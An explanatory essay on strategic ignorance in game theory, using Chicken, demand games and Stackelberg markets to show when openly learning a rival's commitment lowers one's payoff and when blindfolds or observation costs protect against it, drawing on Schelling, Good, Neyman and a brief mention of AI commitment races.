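# Strategic ignorance and the danger of learning about others' commitments

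## How can finding out about someone's commitment leave you worse off?

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to learn something because other people would act differently if they knew that you knew it. Economists, including Taneva and Wiseman (2025) in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, use the term for players who publicly refuse to look at information meant for them. Free information never leaves you worse off if you decide alone, since you can ignore it, but it can if you face a rival. If the rival knows that you will see what she has committed to and then make the best of it, she has a reason to commit to something that suits her and not you.

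*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Schelling (1956), is an early statement of the point and covers subjects from house prices and wage talks to the threat of massive retaliation. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) extended the worry to AI systems, which might alter their own code to bind themselves far more firmly than people can. The logic is the same in both settings and requires only a few terms from game theory.

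### Two drivers on a narrow road

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each person gets depends on the others' choices as well as her own. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and it already includes everything she cares about, such as money, pride, spite and fear of injury. Her best response is the action that gives her the highest payoff, given what the others do. When every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, the combination is a Nash equilibrium. No player can gain by changing only her own action, so even if they all heard the equilibrium predicted, none would have a reason to deviate from it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a Nash equilibrium as a complete prediction.

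A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The payoffs in the examples here are common knowledge.

The standard example is Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
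| You go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

You do better by going straight if the other driver swerves (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and by swerving if she goes straight (1 rather than 0). Suppose you both choose at the same moment, without signals, and nothing about the situation suggests which of you should give way. The natural equilibrium to look for is then one in which you both use the same strategy.

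Let p be the chance that she goes straight. Your expected payoff is 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p from swerving and 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p from going straight. You are willing to mix between the two only if these are equal, which happens when p is one half. The same calculation applies to her. So each of you goes straight half the time, you crash in one game out of four, and your expected payoffs are both 2.

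Now suppose the only change is that, before you choose, the other driver locks her steering wheel in the straight position. You can see this, and she knows you can. Your best response is to swerve, so you get 1 and she gets 4. The information was true and free, and you acted on it sensibly, but you got half of what you could have expected without it.

Once her wheel is locked, looking is good for you. If you can't see the lock, you go on tossing your mental coin and get 1 half the time and 0 half the time, or 0.5 on average. If you see it, you get 1. The harm comes from her expecting you to look. If she had known that you couldn't see her wheel, she would have had no reason to lock it, because locking it would have brought her 4 half the time and a crash half the time, an average of 2, which is what she gets without a lock.

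The figure of 2 depends on which equilibrium you assume. Chicken has two others, one in which you go straight and she swerves and one in which you swerve and she goes straight. If local custom already told you both that you give way, you would have got 1 anyway, so seeing her locked wheel takes nothing from you. If custom favoured you, seeing it lowers your payoff by 3. If you had agreed to settle the matter by a coin toss that both of you could watch, you would have averaged 2.5. The payoff matrix doesn't determine which of these cases applies. In all of them, you can guarantee yourself at least 1 by swerving, so no equilibrium gives you less than that, and seeing her locked wheel reduces you to that minimum.

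### How a person binds herself

A commitment is a step that binds an agent to a later action, or to a rule for choosing one, even if the agent would then prefer otherwise. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to him, so has no reason to believe him when he says he will go no higher than $16,000. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can then either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

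Schelling (1960) later restated this for any payoff table in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, where committing yourself means visibly and irreversibly reducing some of your own payoffs. This works in Chicken too. Suppose the other driver arranges, in front of you, to lose 2 points if she swerves. Swerving now gives her 1 instead of 3 if you swerve as well, and −1 instead of 1 if you don't. Going straight still gives her 4 or 0. Going straight is now better for her whatever you do, so you swerve. She gains without ever losing the 2 points, even though her commitment made some of her possible outcomes worse and none better.

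A threat is a commitment to do something bad for both sides unless the other side complies. The locked wheel isn't quite a threat, because the driver will go straight whatever you do. Someone who makes a threat would rather not carry it out, either beforehand or once the other side has refused, so the threat works only if it is credible, meaning that the other side has reason to believe she would do it. In Schelling's example, a stranger on the porch threatens to stab himself unless the householder gives him $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the threat is then more believable.

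Binding oneself is harder in practice than in these examples. The seller of the house, for instance, could find the third party and pay him a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, only devices that are mostly ambiguous or unreliable. The danger is therefore smaller in everyday life, where few people can bind themselves at will, than among agents that can.

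### Dividing a hundred points

Chicken has only two actions, so the demand game better shows how much a visible commitment can take from the other player. Two players can share 100 points, and each claims a whole number of them. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each player gets what she claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

When the players write down their claims in secret, any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, whether it is 50 and 50, 70 and 30, or 99 and 1. In practice, people tend to claim half, because the even split is the only division that each player can expect the other to expect. Schelling put the problem to an informal sample of 40 people, with a hypothetical $100 at stake, and 36 of them claimed $50.

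Now suppose one player claims first and the other sees her claim before making his own. She claims 99. The second player can claim 1 and get 1, or claim more and get nothing. If points are all he cares about, he claims 1. The first player foresees this, which is why she claimed 99. (Claiming 100 would be unwise, since he would then lose nothing by making a claim that left them both with nothing.) The second player has gone from a likely 50 to a certain 1 only because he saw her claim before making his own. Going first helps her only if he sees what she claimed. If he couldn't see it, and she knew this, claiming 99 would be reckless, since it would succeed only if he happened to claim 1.

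In *Do people make strategic commitments?*, Poulsen and Roos (2010) based a laboratory experiment on this version of the game and added an option for the second player to commit, before play began, not to see the claim.

The second player might well refuse 1 point out of 100 from someone who had just taken 99. Schelling likewise notes that his house seller might be angry enough to refuse the sale out of spite. Such anger belongs in the payoffs, where it reduces how much the first player can take but still lets her take more than half. If she knows that the second player would rather have nothing than accept fewer than 20 points, she claims 80.

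### Schelling on being out of reach

If a commitment works only when the other side sees it, then a bargainer who cannot see it has some protection. Schelling reached this conclusion by imagining a culture in which any offer that ends with "cross my heart" binds the speaker absolutely. Whoever makes such an offer first wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. He then has the parties bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both may sign incompatible offers and end with no sale. The advantage may well go to a party who cannot receive messages, as long as the other side knows this. No letter can stop him from making his own commitment, so the other side sees that it can prevent a stalemate only by showing restraint itself.

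The essay applies the same reasoning to extortion. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he cannot find at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the family. Schelling suggests a law, which he admits is perhaps impractical, that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Kidnapping would then be unprofitable because nobody could deliver a demand to them.

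In Schelling's other example, from the 1960 book, two parachutists have landed apart and must meet, but both dislike walking. If they can talk, they will haggle over the meeting place. But suppose one announces where he is and says he will wait there because his radio can send but not receive. The other has to walk the whole way, because nobody would hear a counteroffer. Schelling tested a related problem with a questionnaire. Player A knew where B was, B didn't know where A was, and both knew this. Most people in B's position stayed where they were, and nearly all in A's position accepted that they would have to do the walking.

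Schelling concludes from cases like these that "genuine ignorance can be an advantage to a player", provided the opponent recognises the ignorance and takes it into account. A person who is secretly ignorant gets no protection, because the other side commits as if that person could see, and then both may lose. A player also has to be deaf or stubborn before the other side commits. Schelling remarks that it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat already made. He later adds that a rational player cannot leave a delivered letter unopened, because the sender assumed that he would open it and has acted accordingly. The driver is in the same position, since with the wheel already locked she gets 1 by looking and 0.5 by not looking.

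Making yourself unable to receive messages is itself a commitment, and it can backfire if both people do it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, retells the parachute story, but in its version the lucky parachutist broke his receiver on purpose. A reader asked what would happen if both parachutists had read the book. The reply was that the game then becomes Chicken, and each breaks his radio with some probability. If both do, they can end up sitting on separate hills.

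### The argument in three steps

Learning about others' commitments can hurt a best-responder, an agent that always adapts to the commitments it has learned of. Kokotajlo calls such an agent a "consequentialist", using the word more narrowly than philosophers do. The agent considers only the consequences of its current options, and does not care whether somebody made those options bad on purpose.

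1. When a best-responder notices that someone has made a commitment, it yields, because yielding now pays it more than anything else it could do.
2. Others foresee this, and so they make commitments for it to notice.
3. The agent would therefore rather have made a commitment of its own before it noticed theirs.

In a game of Chicken, an agent that best-responds will yield, almost by definition, once it sees that the other driver has locked the steering wheel. Anyone who rejects this step has to explain how an agent could see the locked wheel and still have good reason to drive on. The argument also predicts that others will commit, and that prediction can be wrong. They will commit only if they have some way to bind themselves and believe that the agent will both find out and adapt.

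Committing without looking can be the better choice even when it carries a large risk of disaster. Suppose you can lock your wheel now, without looking, and there is a chance q that the other driver has already locked hers. Looking takes long enough for her to lock her wheel if she hasn't already. If you look first, you will see a locked wheel in either case, so you will swerve and get 1. If you lock without looking, you crash if she locked first, and otherwise she sees your locked wheel and swerves. Your expected payoff is then 4(1 − q), which is more than 1 for any q below three quarters. But she can make the same calculation, and if you both act on it before either has looked, you both get 0.

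## When does more information help, and when does it hurt?

Seeing the locked wheel lowered your payoff only because the other driver expected you to see it. If a machine steers the oncoming car by tossing a fair coin, and your payoffs are still those in the Chicken table, you average 2 without looking, whether you swerve or go straight. If you can see how the coin fell, you go straight when the car is about to swerve, which gets you 4, and swerve when it's about to go straight, which gets you 1, for an average of 2.5. Looking can only help here because the machine steers the same way whether you look or not.

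### Deciding alone

The statistician I. J. Good published a short general proof of this in 1967. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler traces the argument back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, two founders of modern decision theory.

Say that you have to choose an action and can first make a free observation. Let a₀ be the action you would take without looking, and let p(e) be the probability that you will see e. After seeing e, you take whichever action has the highest expected payoff given e. Since a₀ is still open to you, you can expect at least as much as a₀ would give you. Now average over everything you might see, writing E for an expected payoff:

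Σ p(e) · max E[a | e] ≥ Σ p(e) · E[a₀ | e] = E[a₀]

The left side is your expected payoff if you look, and the right side is your expected payoff if you don't. Looking is strictly better if there is any chance of seeing something that would make another action better than a₀. As Savage wrote, "the person is free to ignore the observation".

In the early 1950s David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every lone decision-maker, whatever she is deciding. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, state his theorem in terms of garbling, which means deliberately adding noise to a signal. Suppose one camera trained on the machine's coin is right 90% of the time and another is right 70% of the time. Reversing one in four of the better camera's reports at random makes them exactly as reliable as the worse camera's,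 because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. So the better camera is at least as good for any decision, since you could always garble its reports and act on the result. Blackwell also proved the converse. If no garbling of source A reproduces source B, then B is the better source for some decision.

With the coin-tossing car, you average 2 with no camera, 2.2 with the worse camera, 2.4 with the better one and 2.5 if you can see the coin yourself. For someone deciding alone, more information in Blackwell's sense never lowers the average payoff.

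### What changes when somebody reacts

The equality in Good's proof holds only if the probabilities are the same whether you look or not. Decision theorists call this condition act-state independence. The state is whatever you are uncertain about, here the oncoming car's move, and it must not depend on your act, here looking. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with identifying the failure of this condition as a separate reason free information can have negative value.

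When a person is driving the other car, the condition fails. The chance that she goes straight is one half if she thinks you can't see her, and 1 if she knows you can. Good proved that looking is at least as good as not looking when the odds are the same either way, but here looking changes the odds. You are still free to ignore what you see, as Savage remarked, but that won't restore the old odds, because she has already chosen her move expecting you to use what you see.

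Good's theorem also assumes that you expect to choose the best action after learning, that your preferences stay the same, and that you revise your beliefs by the standard rules of probability. Wheeler argues that even a person who is entirely alone can be worse off for learning something if her probabilities are imprecise. Such a person might pay at most 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if Germany wins the World Cup, but refuse to sell the same ticket for less than 90. Evidence can sometimes widen the gap between those two prices. These exceptions don't depend on anyone else's reaction, and the driver in Chicken loses even if her probabilities are precise.

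### Looking in secret and looking openly

We can compare three versions of the encounter with the human driver, starting again from the equilibrium in which you each go straight half the time.

| | How often she goes straight | Your expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| You don't look | Half the time | 2 |
| You look, and she doesn't expect it | Half the time | 2.5 |
| You look, and she knows you will | Always | 1 |

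The value of information is your expected payoff with it minus your expected payoff without it. That value is +0.5 if you look in secret and −1 if you look openly, although you would see the same thing either way.

Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, drew the same distinction for facts about the world. They call information "secret" if one player has it without the other knowing, and "private" if only one player has it but both know who does.

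Real cases often lie between these extremes, because she may only suspect that you will look. Suppose you look with probability h, and both of you know h. Let x be the probability that you go straight when you haven't looked.

- If she goes straight, she gets 4 when you look, because you see her coming and swerve. When you don't look, she gets 4(1 − x) on average.
- If she swerves, she gets 1 when you look, because you see it and go straight. When you don't look, she gets 3 − 2x on average.

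Her advantage from going straight is therefore 3h + (1 − h)(1 − 2x). You deter her most by going straight every time you haven't looked, which makes x equal to 1 and her advantage 4h − 1. If h is above one quarter, her advantage is still positive, so she goes straight whatever you do, and you get 1 whether you look or not.

When h is below one quarter, you can keep her unsure whether you will go straight. If h is 0.1, for example, you need to go straight two times in three when you haven't looked. She is then willing to mix half and half, as before, and you get 2 when you don't look and 2.5 when you do. (The lopsided equilibrium from the original game, in which she always goes straight, also remains.) A little suspicion therefore need not hurt you, since your average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.1 as h approaches one quarter. Beyond that point it falls to 1.

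### Neyman's objection

The table above compares two games, one in which you can see the other driver and one in which you can't. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that such a comparison is not a sound way to measure the value of information. If the other driver knows that you can now see her, she has learned something too, so it is wrong to say, as people usually do, that only your information has changed.

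Neyman's remedy is to compare both situations within one larger game. He proves that if only one player's information improves, that player is then never worse off in equilibrium. For example, the game with the probability h contains a version of you who looks and a version who doesn't, and the other driver can't tell which one she has met. When h is below one quarter and the other driver is mixing, the version who looks gets 2.5 and the version who doesn't gets 2. When h is above one quarter, both get 1. The version who looks never does worse, because the other driver has to treat both alike. Her behaviour is then as fixed as the machine's, so Good's proof applies again.

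This preserves the idea that knowledge itself is harmless. Whatever others believe about you, you do at least as well with the facts as without them, so looking in secret is safe. But you can do worse if looking changes what they believe. If you can put on a blindfold in front of the other driver, you are in effect choosing between a game in which h is 0 and one in which h is 1, and your payoff differs between them. Lehrer and Rosenberg likewise read Neyman as pointing out that a player might prefer not to receive information because the others would know he was receiving it.

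So the objection corrects the explanation, but the danger remains unless nobody else can observe or infer whether an agent tends to look at others' commitments.

### Harm without any commitment

In Chicken, the other driver can exploit your ability to see her by committing herself to driving straight, or simply by making her move where you can see it. But knowledge that others know you have can also lower your payoff when nobody tries to exploit it.

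In one guessing game, a face-down card is equally likely to be red or black. You name a colour aloud, and then the other player names one. If you both name the same colour, you each get 2, whether or not it is correct. If you name different colours, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

When neither of you has seen the card, her best reply is to contradict you. That gives her a 50% chance of getting 6, for an average of 3, whereas copying you would give her 2. You also average 3.

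Now suppose you look at the card first, in front of her. Naming the true colour is never worse for you than naming the false one. If she copies you, you get 2 either way, and if she contradicts you, you get 6 for the truth and nothing for a lie. She can therefore take your guess as correct, so she copies it and you each get 2, one point less than you would each have got on average if you hadn't looked. If you had looked without her knowing, she would have contradicted you as usual and you would have won 6 every time.

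It also matters who sees the card. If she sees it instead, you guess first without knowing the colour, and she always names the true one. Half the time your guesses match and you get 2 each. The other half, she gets 6 and you get nothing, so she averages 4 and you average 1. You know she has seen the card, just as she knew when you had, but she still gains because you have no useful way to respond.

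A dealer who had peeked at the card could therefore have a large effect on the outcome just by choosing whom to tell. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies such an outsider, called the maven, who takes no part in the game but has information that matters to the players. The paper defines an "inducible set" of all the outcomes that the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information, and uses it to calculate what the maven's information is worth. In the card game, the second guesser would pay up to 1 to see the card. You would pay up to 1 to stop the dealer from openly showing it to you, and up to 2 to stop him from showing it to her.

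You can't escape the loss by looking at the card and then guessing at random anyway, because she has no reason to believe you would guess at random. Wheeler retells an example by the game theorist Martin Osborne that isolates this difficulty. In a version with its one adjustable payoff set to a convenient value, you choose between a safe action and two gambles, one right and one wrong, with even odds on which is which. At the same moment, a partner decides whether to rely on you.

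- If she relies on you, you get 2 for the safe action, 3 for the right gamble and nothing for the wrong one. She gets 2 if you took the safe action and nothing if you gambled.
- If she doesn't rely on you, she gets 1 for certain, and your own payoffs shrink to a tenth of what they would have been.

If you don't know which gamble is right, gambling is worth 1.5 to you and the safe action is worth 2, so you take the safe action. She foresees this and relies on you, and you both get 2. If she knows you have found out which gamble is right, she expects you to take it, because it gives you more than the safe action whatever she does. So she doesn't rely on you, and you get 0.3 while she gets 1. You would gladly promise to take the safe action, but she knows you would gain by breaking the promise.

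In Chicken the harm came from the other side's power to commit, but here it comes from your own inability to commit. You would keep your 2 if you could bind yourself to the safe action, or if you could publicly refuse the information, as the players in Taneva and Wiseman's model can. Wheeler connects the example with the used-car market, where customers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad may be too wary to buy any. A warranty is the usual solution, but the dealer wouldn't need one if customers knew that he couldn't tell the cars apart either.

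Cheap access to information can also hurt the player who has it. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), player A can pay for a chance of seeing player B's move. In most of the paper's games, A does better when the information is cheaper. In one game, though, B has a safe option with nothing to gain or lose, and she chooses it more often as A's information gets cheaper. A would rather be able to commit to ignoring what he sees, so that B would keep playing.

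Both players lose in the card game and in Osborne's game, but sometimes the uninformed player gains. Teneketzis and Castanon found a case in which two players disagree about which of two situations they are probably in, and each wrongly assumes that the other shares her estimate. One player could lose by openly learning which situation was real, while the other, who learned nothing, did better than before. The first player would have gained if she had learned the same fact in secret.

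### When is more information safe?

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that each player in such a game has only one equilibrium payoff, and that getting more information can never reduce it. The reason is close to Good's. Your equilibrium payoff is the most you can guarantee yourself whatever your opponent does. Learning something adds to your strategies without removing any, so this guarantee can't go down. It also holds if your opponent knows that you have learned something, because it already allows for anything she might do.

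For the same reason, your opponent gains nothing by making a commitment in front of you. If she visibly binds herself to play rock, you play paper. Locking the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only because a crash is bad for both drivers, so she can rely on you to swerve.

Lehrer and Rosenberg show that Blackwell's ranking of information sources also holds in repeated zero-sum games in which one player receives a signal about the game. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* shows that each player still gains from knowing more when both have incomplete information.

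The opposite extreme is games in which the players want the same thing. An outcome is Pareto-best if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. *Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) considers games in which only one combination of payoffs is Pareto-best once the players have the extra information, so everyone has the same favourite outcome. It proves that this outcome is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium the players could have reached with less information is better for any of them. For example, two friends trying to find each other in a strange town both want to meet, and having a map doesn't give them conflicting goals. The theorem does not guarantee that players will reach the best outcome, because a game may also have worse equilibria.

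Scarsini and colleagues also prove a converse. For any range of possible payoffs with more than one Pareto-best point, there is a game with that range in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Other games with the same range of payoffs may not have this problem, and the player who is worse off need not be the one who learned something. In a zero-sum game, for instance, the opponent suffers. Chicken has three Pareto-best outcomes in its table (3 each, or 4 for one driver and 1 for the other), so the theorem does not guarantee that information is safe there, and the driver who looks openly does lose.

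Most situations lie between pure conflict and pure agreement. Slightly changing a game's parameters, such as the reliability of each player's signals, usually changes both how much a player knows and what she gets in equilibrium. Bertschinger, Wolpert and co-authors proved that in all but exceptional games, some small change would leave the player knowing slightly more and earning slightly less, so the marginal value of information can be negative.

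A geometrical picture makes this less surprising. Think of each possible change to the game as a direction. The player's information rises fastest in one direction and her payoff rises fastest in another. Unless those two directions coincide, there is some direction in which her information goes up while her payoff goes down. But the result assumes that the game can be changed in any direction, and the harmful change may combine a clearer signal with something quite different that does the damage. If only the accuracy of your camera can change, and the oncoming car steers by coin flip, a more accurate camera can't hurt you. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that information is safe in games, but it gives little indication of how often a realistic improvement in someone's information would hurt her.

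### A test to apply

Before learning something, it helps to ask who will know that you know it and whether they would act differently because of it. That includes anyone who could work out that you were going to learn it.

If nobody would know you had looked, or nobody could do anything about it, you are in the same position as a lone decision-maker and should look. This applies to the weather forecast and to the second guesser in the card game, whose opponent knows she has seen the card but can only guess blindly.

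If somebody would act differently because they know you have the information, the next question is whether the change would suit you. Often it would. Suppose you and a friend want to meet at one of two cafés. If you can't see which one she picks, you may meet only half the time. If you can see her choice, you will always meet, and if she knows you can see it, she can pick the café you both prefer. Her reaction makes your information worth more. In Chicken, the other driver reacts by driving straight at you, so the information hurts you.

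Secrecy is also harder to rely on over many encounters, because other people can learn how often you look even if they never catch you looking. With the Chicken payoffs, a driver who looks one time in five can still average 2.1. If she looks one time in three and other drivers find out, she averages 1 across all encounters, including those in which she doesn't look.

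## Does refusing to look protect you?

If other people can work out how often you look, you might instead make it obvious that you never look. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of a driver who wins at Chicken by throwing out her steering wheel. A reader replied in the comments that the other driver can wear a blindfold. A commitment changes what people do only if they find out about it, so hers fails if he can't see that she has thrown out the wheel.

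A driver who knows you can't see her gains nothing by locking her wheel. So if she sees you put on a blindfold before she has touched the wheel, you can expect to average 2 instead of 1. The protection is somewhat weak, because she also loses nothing by locking it, and if she does so out of habit or spite, you average 0.5.

### Three conditions

The blindfold protects you only if the other driver knows about it, you can't take it off, and you put it on before she locks her wheel.

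If she doesn't know that you are refusing to look, she will assume that you are watching the road and lock her wheel as usual. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) illustrates how little a hidden refusal achieves. In its example, two firms sell the same product. The leader chooses a large or a moderate output, and then the follower chooses a moderate or a small one. The leader's profit comes first in each cell.

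| | Follower: moderate output | Follower: small output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: moderate output | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: large output | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

The follower is better off if she can't see the leader's output and both firms know this, because each then produces a moderate amount and gets 6. If she can see it, the leader produces a large amount, and she cuts back and gets only 2.

But suppose the leader can't tell whether the follower is looking, and thinks she is with probability p. If she expects a large output, she will produce the small amount even without looking, so a large output earns him 7. If he switched to a moderate output, he would get 6 if she was looking, because she would produce a moderate amount too, and 10 if she wasn't, because she would still produce the small amount. Switching would therefore earn him 10 − 4p on average, which is no more than 7 when p is at least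 three quarters. In that case he produces the large amount, and she gets 2 whether she looked or not.

When p is below two thirds, the leader produces a moderate amount and the follower gets 6 whether or not she looked. Between two thirds and three quarters, he randomises, and she averages about 3.3 if she looked and 2.7 if she didn't. So in this market she never earns more by secretly refusing to look, and sometimes she earns less.

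A blindfold that you can easily take off doesn't protect you. Once the other driver has made her move, peeking can only help you. She knows this, so she expects you to peek and treats you like a driver who can see. The blindfold also fails if you have a passenger who can watch the road and shout.

The order matters because putting on a blindfold can't unlock a wheel that is already locked, and in practice neither of you may know who acted first. Suppose she locks her wheel while you are tying on your blindfold, and neither of you notices what the other has done. If you then toss your coin, the mistake lowers your score by 1.5 points on average and doesn't lower hers.

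### Two blindfolded drivers

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, like the parachutist's broken receiver. By refusing to look (or, for an AI system, refusing to simulate the other side), you bind yourself to act on what you already believed, and you hope that others will see this and adapt. He therefore thought that drivers in Chicken who could wear blindfolds would still be in a commitment race, but they would be racing to make a different commitment.

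The Chicken payoffs bear him out. Suppose each driver first decides, in public, whether to wear a blindfold, and can then lock her wheel.

- If only you wear one, she can see your wheel but you can't see hers. You lock yours in front of her and she swerves, so you get 4 and she gets 1.
- If neither of you wears one, you race to lock your wheels. If you are equally likely to be first, and whoever is second sees this and swerves, you each average 2.5.
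- If you both wear one, there is no point in locking anything. You are back to choosing blindly, and in the symmetric equilibrium you crash in a quarter of your meetings and average 2 each.

| | Other driver can see | Other driver wears a blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| You can see | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| You wear a blindfold | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each of you does better with a blindfold, whatever the other does, so you both wear one and get 2 each. You would each have got 2.5 if neither of you had worn one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

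The figure of 2.5 assumes that you never both lock your wheels at the same moment. If there is a chance c that you do and crash, racing is worth only 2.5(1 − c), which is less than 2 when c is above one fifth. Blindfolds are then better for both of you than an open race, even though you still crash a quarter of the time. The advantage of the reader's proposal over an open race grows as c rises.

It also relies on each driver knowing that the other is blindfolded. If you each cover your eyes and lock your wheel, expecting the other to see it and swerve, you are certain to crash.

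The reader also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps to show whether the other driver has swerved. You would then know what she was doing but not whether she still had a steering wheel. The reader argued that if both drivers did this, they would be playing ordinary Chicken again, but neither would have a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo objected that a driver with a scanner loses to one with only a blindfold, who can't react and so will keep going. The driver with the scanner will hear this and give way. The reader replied that more information can help you avoid a crash, and that going without a scanner helps only if the other driver knows you have none.

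Each of them is right about a different case. If she wears a plain blindfold, a scanner works just like looking at her with your own eyes. It raises your average to 2.5 if she doesn't know about it, but if she saw you fit it before she covered her eyes, she goes straight every time and you get 1. A scanner that reports her move in time for you to react therefore removes most of the blindfold's protection. One advantage remains, which is that she can't prove to you that she is unable to swerve. If she has a scanner too, you may hold out in the hope that she will swerve first.

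### A blurred view, or one that costs money

A series of results in economics suggests that something much less extreme than a blindfold, such as a slightly dirty windscreen or a small charge for looking, might be enough to protect you.

The series began with Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), which considers a second player who sees the first player's move with a small chance of error. In the market above, suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is wrong one time in a hundred, and everyone is certain that the leader will produce the large amount. The follower will then put any report of a moderate output down to error, and produce the small amount whatever the report. The leader can therefore switch to a moderate output without provoking any reaction, and earn 10 instead of 7. Since it would switch, nobody could have been certain of the large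 output in the first place. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is the one in which both produce moderate amounts and earn 6, as if the leader's output were invisible.

Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, reached a similar result for a follower who can see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay for it. If she is sure that he has chosen the large output, paying even a cent to confirm it is a waste. He knows she won't look, so he again switches away from the large output. However low the price, the leader's advantage disappears in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. The blog post *The Paradox of Commitment* (2014) concludes that the follower doesn't need to commit to not looking, because a small cost of looking is enough.

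The other side has to know that you aren't looking, but they can sometimes work this out without seeing it. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out, Vardy's game is equivalent to one in which the follower decides at the start whether to look, and the leader doesn't see her decision. She is still protected, because he can work out that she has no reason to pay to look. In Chicken, looking is free, so the other driver has no grounds for thinking that you won't look unless your refusal is visible.

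The restriction to pure strategies matters. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise, and that it gives the leader almost his full advantage when errors are rare. Huck and Müller (1998) report in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that van Damme and Hurkens saw no good reason to exclude such equilibria.

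The version in which looking lowers the follower's payoff is easier to calculate. Suppose looking lowers it by 0.1, and the leader produces the large amount 95% of the time and the moderate amount 5% of the time. The follower looks 75% of the time and adapts to what she sees. When she doesn't look, she produces the small amount.

- Without looking, she averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.1. With looking, she averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 − 0.1, which is also 2.1.
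- The leader gets 7 from the large output. From the moderate output he averages ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 10, which is also 7.

Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. The leader's occasional moderate output gives the follower a reason to look, and her looking keeps him from choosing that output more often. He gets the whole benefit of commitment, and she gets 2.1 instead of the 6 she would have got if she had been unable to look. With a free report that is wrong one time in a hundred, the corresponding equilibrium gives him about 6.98.

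So a small obstacle protects the follower completely in one equilibrium and hardly at all in another. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing between equilibria picks the one that favours the leader. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Oechssler and Schlag found in 2000 that nearly all the learning and evolutionary processes they tried led the other way. In the laboratory, Huck and Müller saw play move towards the leader's advantage.

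Results for other games are just as divided. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that a small cost of looking removes the value of commitment in many standard games, but that this value returns if the players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the first player's advantage in contests where the second player can pay to observe more precisely. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with more than two players, small observation errors can eliminate some of the outcomes that perfect observation would allow. At least one of those outcomes survives almost unchanged, unless the payoffs line up in some special way.

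Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that this protection is unlikely to hold in practice. It requires the follower to be certain of what the leader did, so that she would learn nothing by looking. If she has the slightest doubt about his preferences, beliefs or good sense, she has a reason to look, which gives him a reason to commit. An agent that has just met a stranger will nearly always have such doubts, so it shouldn't rely on a small cost of looking to protect it.

 

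Bagwell's argument also has less force in Chicken. As Huck and Müller state his theorem, the game with errors has the same pure equilibria as the game where both players move at once, provided the second player has a single best response to each move. The market has only one such equilibrium, but Chicken has two. If your view of the other driver's wheel is slightly unreliable, there is still an equilibrium in which she goes straight and you swerve. In the other, you go straight whatever you think you see, and she swerves. The games differ because the market leader would want to abandon his large output if nobody were watching, whereas a driver going straight at someone who swerves has no reason to change course.

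Similarly, in the demand game, the second player can keep claiming 50 if the report is unreliable. But he has to be so sure of an even split that he dismisses a report of 99 as a misprint, and it's hard to believe anyone would be that sure if misprints are rare.

Not looking can also block commitments that would help you. *The Paradox of Commitment* describes a game in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if neither does. If the first player cheats while the second cooperates, she gets 4 and he gets 1. If he cooperated only after seeing her do so, she would have to cooperate to get 3. But once he is sure that she will, he won't give up any of his payoff to check. She would then cheat, so they end up not cooperating and get 2 each. He would do better to give up some of his payoff for the check in advance, where she can see him do it.

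### Refusing a report

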